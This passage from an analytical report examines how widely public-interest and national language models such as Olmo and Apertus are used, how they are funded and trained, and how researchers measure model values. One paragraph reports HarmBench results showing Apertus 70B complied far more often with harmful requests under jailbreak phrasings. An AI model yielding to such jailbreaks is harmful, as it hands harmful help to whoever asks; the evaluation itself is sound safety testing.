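Converting these counts to shares requires the platform's total. A Mozilla report, as summarised by the technology news site Tech.eu, put it at 25 trillion tokens a week in spring 2026, five times the level about six months earlier. That implies about 0.7 trillion a day in late 2025 and 3.6 trillion a day by the spring. Based on the lower total, Olmo 3.1 Think had about one token in 53,000 in January, or 0.002%. After the free period, the two versions together had between one token in 290,000 and one in 1.5 million, depending on how far the platform had grown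 by then. A single day may also not be typical.

If an exchange with the Think model used 3,000 tokens, the model's March traffic would amount to only about 400 exchanges a day. One programmer with an AI coding agent can use more tokens than that in a morning.

Ai2's share of tokens is also far below its share of language model downloads, which was around 1%. In its best recorded month, Olmo 3.1 Think had about 0.006% of OpenRouter's open-weight tokens. Ai2's other models on the platform would have needed more than a hundred times as much traffic as Olmo 3.1 Think to close the gap. The gap probably has two causes. Automatic tests and repeat requests inflate download counts, and researchers who want to study or adapt Olmo have to download it because they cannot do that work through OpenRouter. These researchers do use the model, but their work sends no tokens through a public service.

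The fall in traffic when the free period ended is surprising, because Aubakirova and colleagues found only a weak link between price and use. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price went with 0.5 to 0.7% more use, and IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro had hardly any traffic even though it cost less than four cents per million tokens. Free models may be an exception, since they attract people who are testing software or who won't enter a payment card. Some people may also have tried Olmo when it was new and moved on, since it was a month old in January and three months old in March.

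At the listed prices, a day of paid traffic would have brought in about 57 cents for the Think model in March and about 38 cents for the Instruct model in February. Running a 32-billion-parameter model requires expensive hardware, which costs the same whether or not anyone sends a request. This would explain why companies stop hosting such models, and why Artificial Analysis found no public API for Olmo 3.1 Think. OpenRouter's *Ai2* page still lists nine of the institute's models, but it shows the note "Not enough data to display yet" instead of the number of requests.

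Aubakirova and colleagues offer one reason why a late model may struggle to keep its users. They grouped people by the month they began using a model and counted how many came back. For a few models, the earliest group stayed much longer than later ones. The researchers suggest that these users had a task no earlier model could do well, and built their work around the first model that could. Llama 4 Maverick had no such group, and its users left at similar rates whichever month they started. If the explanation is right, a general-purpose model released a year or more behind the frontier will rarely attract loyal users, because an existing model already does the job. It could still attract them with a task that the leading companies have neglected, such as translation into Romansh. But the evidence is observational, and early users may simply be more committed.

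No public token count seems to exist for Apertus, EuroLLM, SEA-LION or the Korean national models, on OpenRouter or anywhere else. EUrouter, a service that routes requests within the European Union, sells access to Apertus 70B at $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. At least one company therefore thinks the model has paying customers, but it doesn't say how many. The best available upper limit for national models is still 2.4% of open-weight tokens, and their real shares are probably thousands of times smaller, as Olmo's was.

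### People who use a company's own app

Nearly all ordinary users use AI through an app that the model's developer runs. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT in September 2026. If each of them used about 21,000 tokens a week, ChatGPT alone would match the 25 trillion tokens a week that OpenRouter handled in the spring. A single long chat can use that many, because a chatbot processes the whole conversation again each time the user writes.

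People are a better unit than tokens for measuring the value environment. An agent that rewrites a company's software may process 100 million tokens without anyone reading anything about politics, family or religion, while a teenager who asks a chatbot for advice about a friend may use 2,000. Counting tokens would give the agent 50,000 times as much weight as the teenager.

National assistants do not seem to publish comparable user counts. Public AI, which lets anyone chat with Switzerland's Apertus model, does not appear to release one. Even if all of the country's roughly nine million residents used Apertus every week, that would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

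That comparison is a little unfair, because a national model does not need users worldwide to succeed. With a few million users, Apertus could change which values Swiss people encounter in AI systems, so reaching 0.5% of ChatGPT's total would be a great success. A more relevant comparison would be between the shares of Swiss residents who regularly use Apertus and ChatGPT. A survey could measure both, but no published survey appears to have done so for Apertus.

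### What developers report in surveys

Surveys can reach people who run models on their own hardware, which OpenRouter's records cannot. In the most cited recent survey, the research firm SlashData questioned developers for Mozilla in May 2026. Mozilla published the results on 14 July and repeated them in its September report.

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey of 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI functions to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Mozilla shortens this to "79% of developers use open models", omitting that all the respondents were adding AI to their applications. The figure would be far too high for programmers in general if many of them don't build AI into anything. Mozilla's page also gives the sample as more than 950 developers, which is probably the 954 professionals SlashData used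 to compare companies of different sizes, not the whole sample.

The two percentages add up to more than 100 because half of the developers used both open and closed models. Another 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones. Adoption of open models was highest in Greater China and East Asia, at 89% in each.

Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in software that real customers use, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Multiplying these rates by the share of developers who used each type gives about 40% of the whole sample with an open model in production and about 45% with a closed one. Open models therefore lead in overall use but not in production.

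| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Of those users, share in production | 51% | 63% |
| Share of all developers surveyed with one in production | about 40% | about 45% |
| Production rate at small businesses | 53–57% | 54% |
| Production rate at large enterprises | 53–57% | 73% |

The last two rows are the best evidence from 2026 on large companies. SlashData found that closed models reach production much more often in enterprises with over 1,000 employees than in small businesses, while the rate for open models hardly changes with company size. It concludes that a lack of money or skills cannot be what holds open models back, since large companies have more of both. Developers who use open models mostly complained about deployment, scaling and maintenance, and poor model performance was among their least common complaints.

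SlashData's conclusion is plausible for Qwen or DeepSeek but does not carry over to public-interest models. Respondents described the open models they had chosen, which are probably the strong ones. A developer who rejected Apertus for its weak reasoning and picked Qwen would appear in the survey as a satisfied user of open models. Large companies may also prefer closed models because the supplier signs a contract and accepts some liability, which has little to do with tooling.

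Álvaro Ruiz Cubero of SlashData told Mozilla that buyers were prioritising licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%), which could favour public-interest developers. Apertus and Olmo do well on both, but so do several company models with permissive licences, including OpenAI's open-weight models.

McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* (2025) is an older but larger study of enterprises. Conducted with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, it surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries and found that leaders were embracing open-source tools for their performance, ease of use and lower cost. McKinsey lists OLMo among the open model families, alongside Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1, but this is not evidence that companies use it as much as the others. Mozilla or its foundation took part in both surveys, and both organizations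 have a long-standing interest in showing that open source is thriving.

### Why surveys give higher shares than traffic

In May 2026, 79% of SlashData's sample used open models. That month, the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter was somewhere between Dirac's 40% for March and 60% for June, and the share across all AI use was surely much lower. The survey and token figures can both be right, because a survey counts a developer once however little they use a model.

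Open models can have a much larger share of developers than of traffic. Suppose that 100 developers divide in the same proportions as in the survey, so that 50 use both open and closed models, 29 use only open ones and 21 use only closed ones. Everyone who uses a closed model processes a million tokens a month in total, and those who use both kinds send a fifth of that to open models. The 29 who use only open models are mostly still experimenting and process 100,000 tokens each. Open models would then process 12.9 million of the 73.9 million tokens, or 17% of the traffic, although 79% of the developers use them.

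Different assumptions would give a different answer, and open models could even have the larger share of tokens if they did the bulk work. But a survey can count someone who uses both kinds of model as a user of each, while traffic shares divide that person's tokens between them, so a product that people use on the side nearly always looks better in surveys.

Neither kind of evidence measures the use of public-interest models separately. A survey that asked developers which specific models they used and how often could provide the first usage shares for Olmo and Apertus. It would need a large sample, because if one developer in 500 used Olmo, a survey of 1,494 people would find about three.

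### Known deployments of Apertus

There are no traffic or user figures for Apertus, so the best evidence of use is a list of its adopters. After a year, the project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project. Three of the applications built on Apertus show what such a count can include.

In the Canton of Ticino, the translation service most benefits the migration office, which handles personal documents in several languages and needs both accuracy and strong data protection, according to Swissinfo. Damiano Binaghi, of the local AI company Artificialy, called these needs "almost the perfect embodiment of the model's strengths". Swissinfo reports that the canton has decided to migrate to Apertus for administrative documents, while EPFL describes a service that already runs on it, so it is unclear how far the migration has gone.

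Bajour in Basel uses Apertus for its daily newsletter and has also built a search tool for years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to EPFL. The tool helps journalists find cases where politicians acted against their earlier statements. Bajour is making its tools available to other news organisations through a shared publishing system, which could add more users to the list.

The third application is MeditronFO, the EPFL framework for clinical models. Doctors and patients would use Apertus there only through a model that others had trained further. Tech.eu also describes an open medical model that researchers in Lausanne built with the Red Cross and tuned to its humanitarian guidelines, with clinical trials in preparation in Switzerland and Tanzania. It isn't clear whether that model started from Apertus. If it did, the people in those trials would be using a model that reflects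 the Red Cross's values at least as much as those of the Swiss charter.

In these cases, institutions with a choice of models picked Apertus for real work, which download counts cannot show. Their reasons were data protection, languages and transparency. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at Bajour, said that with Apertus "we know what we're building on". OpenRouter would never record this kind of use. An office that translated 300 documents a day, each 2,000 tokens long, into texts of the same length would process 1.2 million tokens, as many as Olmo 3.1 Think had on OpenRouter in March.

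If all 70 deployments were as busy as that imaginary office, they would together process only 84 million tokens a day, about one for every 42,000 that OpenRouter processed in the spring. The project may not know of every deployment, but it would take about three million offices that busy to match OpenRouter's traffic.

The list also comes from the project itself, which has an incentive to notice successes and may not hear when someone gives up. It counts a pilot the same as a service that a whole administration relies on. Depending on how the project counts, the 70 may include trials such as Liip's, which has not led to any client work.

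Other publicly supported projects have even less evidence of use. The company Cosine is training a model called Lumen Sovereign on a British public supercomputer. Tech.eu reports that thirteen organisations, including HSBC, BAE Systems and BT, are helping to design it, but they have not committed to buying anything.

Deployments also differ in how much they expose the public to a model's character. Apertus translates letters for the migration office in Ticino, but the canton decides what the letters say, so the eleven articles of the charter have little effect there. The model has slightly more influence on Bajour's newsletter, where it helps sort political material before an editor makes the final choice. Neither deployment lets members of the public ask Apertus a question and get an answer shaped by its values.

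## Case histories: money, compute and staff

Apertus and Olmo have few users, and those users will probably switch to other models unless newer versions keep coming out. Each new version needs a funder, a large computer and people who know how to train a model on it. Ai2, the Swiss universities and the South Korean government have obtained these in different ways, and frontier models improved in the meantime.

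### Ai2 and its funders

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in 2014. His company Vulcan funded it at first and his estate did later, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST), a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions, which also supports bioscience and environmental work.

In August 2025 the institute gained two more large funders for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project to build fully open models for scientific research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million, and Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is contributing $77 million (Ai2, 2025). GeekWire reported that the project runs for five years, so the $152 million total averages about $30 million a year. Some of the total is infrastructure rather than cash,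 and the project also supports four universities.

Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on data centres, chips and other capital projects in 2026. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of one year of the OMAI award in under two hours, and of the FFST's entire $3.1 billion in about eight days. These comparisons overstate the difference in AI funding, because Meta's data centres also run Facebook, Instagram and their advertising, and Ai2 also has the Allen money. But even 1% of Meta's planned spending would be nearly 50 times one year of the OMAI award.

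Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, discussed this problem publicly in March 2026, when chief executive Ali Farhadi left after two and a half years. Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Asked why Farhadi couldn't do that at Ai2, Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donors' money. Hilf and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, so their talks began around September 2025, weeks after the OMAI award, the largest new grant Ai2 had announced.

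The terms of the Allen money were changing too. Anonymous people with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the FFST was replacing its general annual grant with a process in which Ai2 submits proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open-source foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt. The fund's spokesperson said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that its broader strategies were still under development.

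That answer doesn't deny a change in how the fund awards money, and Hilf's public remarks are consistent with the anonymous ones. Neither shows that the FFST has refused to pay for another Olmo, and all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 had full funding. The change still matters because Ai2 is supposed to govern itself, and replacing general grants with project proposals lets the fund, rather than Ai2's own researchers, decide what to build, one project at a time. A family of language models is harder to justify in a proposal than a tool for oncologists, because its benefits are spread over many users who can't be identified in advance.

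In the same month, Microsoft hired Farhadi, Ai2's chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi co-led the Olmo project, and Krishna led the Molmo models, which handle images as well as text. By May at least ten former Ai2 staff had moved to Microsoft, including what GeekWire called the core of the Olmo effort. They joined the Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, where Microsoft said they would work on its main mission and on post-training.

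Ai2 described these as "a small number of departures". Ten people are about 5% of its roughly 200 staff, so the description is fair, but the count doesn't show how hard they will be to replace. Ai2 publishes its data, code and checkpoints, so anyone can repeat what the team did, but these files are less help to a new team deciding what to do when a training run goes wrong or a new method appears elsewhere. Microsoft would have had little reason to hire the people who made the files if the files were enough.

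Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2 who became its interim chief executive, said in a question-and-answer piece the institute published in May that open models "remain fundamental" to its work. He said Ai2 would also put time and energy into AI for scientific discovery, robotics and environmental work. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, stayed, and the project's new Nvidia-powered cluster came into use that month. The board was still looking for a permanent chief executive with both scientific depth and experience of running a nonprofit, which Hilf admitted was a rare combination. GeekWire described the institute as working to regain stability.

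The next Olmo will therefore probably depend more on the NSF and Nvidia than earlier versions did. Both funders want models for scientists, and Nvidia also gains when more people run open models on its chips. Ai2's staff can still choose how Olmo behaves, but this funding makes them less likely to build an assistant for the general public, where a different set of values would reach the most people.

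### Apertus and the Swiss supercomputer

Swiss taxpayers pay for Apertus through its developers, the two federal universities and the supercomputing centre CSCS, so it doesn't depend on one foundation's strategy or on renting chips from a cloud company. But its team has to share the centre's supercomputer. Apertus is the flagship of the Swiss AI Initiative and already uses a significant share of the country's public computing resources, according to Swissinfo. Oleg Lavrovsky, its community lead, acknowledged that how those resources are allocated is "not without debate".

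Training the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, estimated by a rule explained below. A computer that performed a billion billion useful operations every second would need 73 days for that run alone. People might argue about using a public centre's processors this way, because physicists or climate researchers could not use them in the meantime. A company faces the same trade-off, but it can buy more chips if it expects the model to earn money. A public centre has to weigh the value of a language model against that of other research, without sales figures to help justify Apertus.

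The Swiss team did not try to catch up with the frontier as it advanced. Lavrovsky told Swissinfo that the model was meant to give companies, institutions and researchers something to adapt, and was never meant to rival ChatGPT. This approach also let the team use less compute for version 1.5, since continuing to train the existing 70B model took only about an eighth as many operations as the first run.

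That saving won't be available again if version 2.0, planned for 2027, starts from scratch. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy called a two-year lag "enormous in a sector that advances every three months", and Swissinfo notes that closing it would require new training cycles, computing capacity and investment. If version 2.0 came out in July 2027 with the 19-to-30-month lag estimated earlier for version 1.0, it would match a frontier model from 2025. It would have to be much better than version 1.0 just to avoid falling further behind, and its team would have to win the argument over the allocation of machine time again.

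Ai2 could therefore lose its project if a private fund changes its priorities or a company hires its staff. The Swiss team behind Apertus is safer from such sudden changes, but it can't easily train more often, because the public machine is limited in size and other scientists also need it.

### South Korea's moving target

The South Korean government chose five teams of public and private partners to build national foundation models and gave them funding, computing power and data centre support, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The government has been eliminating teams in stages, and three remain: LG AI Research, the telecom company SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

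When South Korea's sovereign model project started in 2025, its goal was to reach about 95% of the performance of the leading global models. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, the government has since acknowledged that the field changed dramatically, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, now says the aim is to bring the models closer to the open-weight models that people use around the world.

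A project that takes a year or more will find it difficult to reach a set percentage of the best score, because that score keeps rising. In the invented benchmark used earlier, the best score rises from 40 in January to 58 in October. A team aiming for 95% of the best score would need 38 points in January but about 55 by October, so it could comfortably pass 38 and still fall well short. The new aim is easier, but it also rises because the best open-weight models are improving quickly too.

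The government has responded with a plan to allocate 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, to a second programme, which would develop frontier models from March 2027. That is 23 times the OMAI award but only about nine days of Meta's planned spending for 2026. Bae said the country needed the second programme to respond to cybersecurity threats and tackle previously unsolved problems. He has repeatedly denied that the government is abandoning the first project, which he says has the separate aim of widening the use of AI in industry and the public sector.

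Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the two can coexist. He argued that if the new programme produces a frontier model, companies and public institutions will use that one, so the government might do better to concentrate its money there. This is a good argument if the programme succeeds, but if it doesn't, Korean institutions will still be choosing between a national model and stronger foreign ones, as they are now.

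Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the first project was also meant to reach the frontier. "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", he said, and he wanted the government to define its goal and how long it would take. He also suggested upgrading existing models instead of starting from scratch, and warned against paying twice for the same data. Unlike Lee, he sees a lasting use for weaker models, because lightweight and industry-specific ones do jobs that don't need a frontier model.

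The government says it will continue to support the two finalists, but it may change the scale and form of that support, and it is considering incentives for those that join the frontier programme. A company that entered one competition may have to prepare for another before the first ends. All three teams have more money than the Apertus developers, but the ministry sets their target and can revise it as frontier models improve.

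### What computing power does and doesn't explain

Public-interest developers usually attribute their lag to a lack of computing power. That is at least partly right about their lag behind the frontier, but it doesn't fit the numbers for Apertus when the comparison is with the best open-weight models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a language model, this rule gives a good approximation:

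operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, or four more. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its team trained version 1.0 on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

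The table compares this with estimates from Epoch AI's May 2026 table and includes Epoch AI's confidence label for each one.

| Model | Released | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 125.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 142.19 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.43 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 145.81 |
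| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 140.79 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.00 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.3 (by the rule above) | – | none |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.22 |

Apertus used slightly more compute than Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, and about one-eightieth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out almost five months later, so its developers could have learned from newer methods. But DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b all came out before Apertus and used less compute. They score between 140 and 146, while Apertus scored no higher than about 127.5 in the earlier comparison. The Swiss team had enough compute for a much stronger model, so most of the gap must have another cause.

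Architecture is one possible explanation. Apertus is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses a different subset of its parameters for each token. It has 235 billion parameters, but only 22 billion are active at a time, and the rule counts only the active ones. If nearly all of its 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations went on pre-training, Alibaba could have trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Apertus had. Processing that many tokens with the Apertus design would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Qwen's larger total parameter count also gives it more room to store what it learns.

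Data would limit Apertus even with a more efficient design. More than doubling the number of tokens would help only if its team could find enough good text that meets its rules on opt-outs and copyright. Companies can solve part of this problem by buying data. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that proprietary developers often use licensed or undisclosed datasets, whereas Apertus relies on public data that others can check. Lack of money may therefore hurt Apertus more by limiting its data than by limiting its computing power.

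Post-training probably matters at least as much. Apertus 1.0, unlike the strongest models in the table, does not reason at length before answering. Developers can gain a lot at this stage without new pre-training, as Olmo did in mathematics from extra reinforcement learning. But the methods change quickly, and few people know them well. Microsoft assigned its recruits from Ai2 to post-training, which suggests that experienced staff are scarce even for a company that can afford nearly any computer.

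Because the Apertus weights are public, another team could test how much of the model's lag comes from post-training. The team could take the base model, the version before post-training, and apply a strong open-weight developer's methods to it. If its ECI score rose by ten points or more, post-training would account for most of the lag, while a small rise would suggest that the data and the architecture matter more. The experiment would cost far less than training a new model.

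The compute estimates leave out failed runs and the smaller experiments that developers use to choose their methods, and a company with a huge computer can run many more of these. Some of Epoch AI's estimates may also include reinforcement learning, which uses compute in other ways. Chinese laboratories and OpenAI may have trained their models partly on the output of stronger ones, and so have benefited from compute that the table lists under another model. Grok 4 is estimated to have used about a hundred times the compute of Qwen3-235B but scores less than two points higher on the ECI, so either Epoch AI's speculative figure is too high or xAI gained little from the extra compute.

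GPT-5 used about ten times as much compute as Apertus, if the estimate is right, and later frontier models probably used more. A public-interest developer needs much more money to match them, but it could match Qwen with the computer the Swiss already have if it found the right people and data.

### Adapting someone else's model

Most countries avoid the cost of training from scratch by adapting an existing model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens of text in the national language takes about 4.2 × 10²² operations, one 150th of the Apertus run. These countries also don't have to collect trillions of tokens, and they benefit from the original developer's work on architecture and post-training.

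*Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026), by the market research firm Counterpoint Research, assesses more than 80 countries outside the United States and China and separates models built from scratch from those that are a "rebranded fine tune" of a foreign one. According to the Romanian news site Financiarul, which took the report's figures from another Romanian outlet, 56% of more than 170 language models in the first half of 2026 were adapted from foreign technology, and Meta's Llama was the base for 38% of those.

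That works out at about 95 adapted models, roughly 36 of them based on Meta's Llama. Counterpoint's full count of sovereign models also includes those trained from scratch, and about one in five of that total was based on Llama. Alibaba's Qwen was the second most common base, and Mistral, Google's Gemma, NVIDIA's Nemotron and DeepSeek were also used.

These figures are second-hand, but a separate count is similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects, which covered 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports that about 40% of the model projects train from scratch, compared with Counterpoint's 44%. Three-fifths of the foreign base models are American, and Llama is again the most common. Mistral and Gemma tie for second in the CNAS count, which differs from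 Counterpoint's. Counterpoint also counts models by private companies such as Mistral and Cohere, so the closeness of the two percentages is partly luck.

Wealthier regions more often train their own models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index* reports from the same Counterpoint study that 59% of sovereign models in Western Europe were built from scratch. In Central Asia and Africa, nearly 80% were adapted from existing models. Sovereign model development in Latin America is mostly in Chile and Brazil, whose developers build on Llama.

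CNAS nevertheless found that the number of projects training models from scratch had roughly doubled every year, because governments worry that foreign providers may cut off their access. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and CNAS considers all of them far behind the frontier.

Neither count measures how much adapted models depend on the original developer. A country that built on Llama can keep using its copy indefinitely, but it cannot make Meta release a newer model. Epoch AI's table lists Muse Spark, Meta's flagship model of April 2026, as available only through an API. If Meta keeps its best models closed, the developers of the 36 or so Llama-based national models can only get a better base by switching to another company's model, and the strongest candidates are now Chinese. Six countries in the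 CNAS index have already turned to Chinese developers. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates used Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from 01.AI.

### Reliance on American suppliers

A country that trains a model from scratch no longer depends on Meta or Alibaba for it, but still depends on chipmakers. Einstein (2026), in *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index*, puts Nvidia's share of the hardware behind sovereign models at 92%. *엔비디아, 소버린 AI 점유율 92%…‘국가 AI’ 시장도 장악*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, adds 4.1% for AMD and 1.7% for Cerebras. All three companies are American, so US suppliers account for nearly 98%. Korean developers are trying to rely less on Nvidia, but Upstage did so by adopting chips from AMD, another American supplier.

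Meinhardt and colleagues argue that buying "sovereignty" from large American companies can deepen a country's reliance on them. They reviewed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS and OpenAI sell to governments under that name. Nvidia offers what it calls AI factories, which are complete computing centres that a country can own and run. The team found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported one. A country that has built its software around Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of it to change supplier. OpenAI offers local versions of its service, which the buyer cannot inspect or modify. The team found 18 initiatives under way in June 2026 in which OpenAI was building data centres, working on education, or both.

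The brief gives examples of problems with such dependence. US export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI chose to shelve its data centre project in Britain. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that a company would not need to promise this if American law did not apply to its local data centres.

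The team reviewed only the main offerings of five companies, and covered smaller suppliers in less detail, so its examples show how dependence can deepen but not how often it does. It did not study national models such as Apertus in their own right. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. Those ties make the brief's criticism of the companies more credible. They are also a reason for more caution about its advice that governments accept some reliance on American suppliers, though the advice is reasonable in itself. The brief recommends open models because a country can host and adapt them without the developer's permission.

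### Whether partial control is enough

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Fortune (2026) that governments can be sure no foreign company or regulator will "pull the plug" only if a domestic company controls the chips, power and data centres. He accepts that most countries can't own every layer, and wants democracies to pool their money behind a few "champions". Cohere would be an obvious candidate, so he has a commercial interest in both arguments.

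Marc Einstein of Counterpoint takes the opposite view. He told Financiarul's source that sovereignty means control and strategic autonomy, but that control is a matter of degree. One way to judge his point is to ask what would happen to a country if its foreign suppliers withdrew.

| What the country uses | If foreign suppliers withdraw | What it would struggle to replace |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign commercial model through an API | The service stops | The model |
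| An adapted foreign model on its own computers | The model keeps running | Newer base models, and chips |
| A model trained from scratch on its own foreign chips | The model keeps running, and the country can train another | Chips |

Recent events show that the large difference between the first row and the others matters in practice. According to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, published by Stanford's international studies institute (FSI), foreign reaction to the US government's decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable model centred on the fear of an American "kill switch". A country that relied on Fable had no remedy, while one that ran an adapted Llama on its own computers would have lost nothing that day, even though Americans had designed both the model and the chips.

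Partial control also gives a government choices. The Canton of Ticino trained Apertus further for its confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the resulting model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. For that task, the canton gave up little capability by keeping the work under Swiss control. The United Arab Emirates has gone further with Falcon H1, which is part of citizen services such as Abu Dhabi's TAMM app, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. A government that owns a model can use it to serve residents who never chose it, which a nonprofit such as Ai2 can't do.

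Choosing where a model runs gives a government only partial control over how it behaves. A government with an adapted model decides which services use it and what instructions it gets, but the original developer chose most of its training. Experiments are needed to show how far later training changes the values the model came with. This partial control also weakens over time. Nobody can switch off the copy of Llama that a ministry already holds, but its scores fall further behind with each new frontier model, and eventually the ministry will need either a new base model from abroad or the money, staff and computing time to train its own.

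## Experiments on whether the developer changes a model's values

When a canton runs Apertus or a ministry adapts Llama, it changes who makes decisions about the AI system. Its users encounter different values only if the model answers differently from the commercial one they would otherwise use. Researchers can test this by asking models from different developers the same questions and comparing the answers, without knowing how many people use each model.

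### How researchers measure a model's values

Most researchers give a model questions from a political or social survey, ask it to choose one of the listed answers, and compare its choices with those of people in a particular country. If 60% of people in a country agree that the state should own the railways, a model that agrees in 95 out of 100 attempts is 35 points away from national opinion, and one that agrees in 65 is 5 points away. A model that always agreed would be 40 points away, even though most people in the country also agree. Researchers average these distances over several hundred questions to find which country's opinions the model most resembles.

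*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to distrust these questionnaires. Small changes in wording can change the answers, and models tend to favour options in certain positions on a list. A model that picked the first option 80% of the time would seem to agree with 80% of statements when "agree" came first and with only 20% when it came last. Answers are especially inconsistent on controversial topics, where researchers most want reliable results. Requiring a model to pick one option also makes it give an opinion when it would normally set out several views. Few people use chatbots this way, so the answers may not reflect what a chatbot writes for its users.

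Refusal tests measure what a model won't do. HarmBench, for example, is a standard set of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and its score is the percentage of attempts in which the model complies. The score also depends on wording. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus 70B complied with 10.3% of plain requests, but with 36.2% when testers used "jailbreaks", phrasings designed to get round refusals. HarmBench leaves out political refusals, such as declining to discuss a country's leaders, so researchers have to test those with a separate list of topics.

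### Nineteen models and 3,991 political figures

Buyl and colleagues ran an experiment more like ordinary use. They asked each of 19 models to describe a person, with a plain prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model the description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral.

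The team repeated this for 3,991 people in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. Everyone included was born after 1850, was alive in 1920 or later, and had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. The team checked the descriptions against these summaries to make sure a model wasn't confusing one person with another.

The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and tagged each person with political ideas, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. They averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags, separately for each combination of model and language. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the directions in which the averages varied most. One direction, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Another, from criticism of China to support for a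 free-market world with several centres of power, accounted for 11.3%.

Prompts in English, French and Spanish clearly moved models towards the progressive end, and prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the nationalist end. The developer's region had a similar effect. Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and models from Arab countries differed most from the others.

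The contrast was clearest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of language and developer, so it overstates the difference a user would see after switching models but not languages.

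The comparisons within one country are more useful for judging the developer's influence, because the language stays the same. Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive causes more highly than xAI's Grok did, while Grok gave higher ratings to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen rated figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups more highly than other Chinese models did, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu aims at the Chinese market and Alibaba at an international one.

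These differences are statistically significant, but it is hard to tell whether a reader would notice them. The regional comparison subtracts each tag's average and each region's average, so it shows relative preferences but not the absolute gap. Each step on the five-point scale is worth 0.25, so a gap of 0.05 between two averages could mean that one model described just one person in five a step more warmly than the other did.

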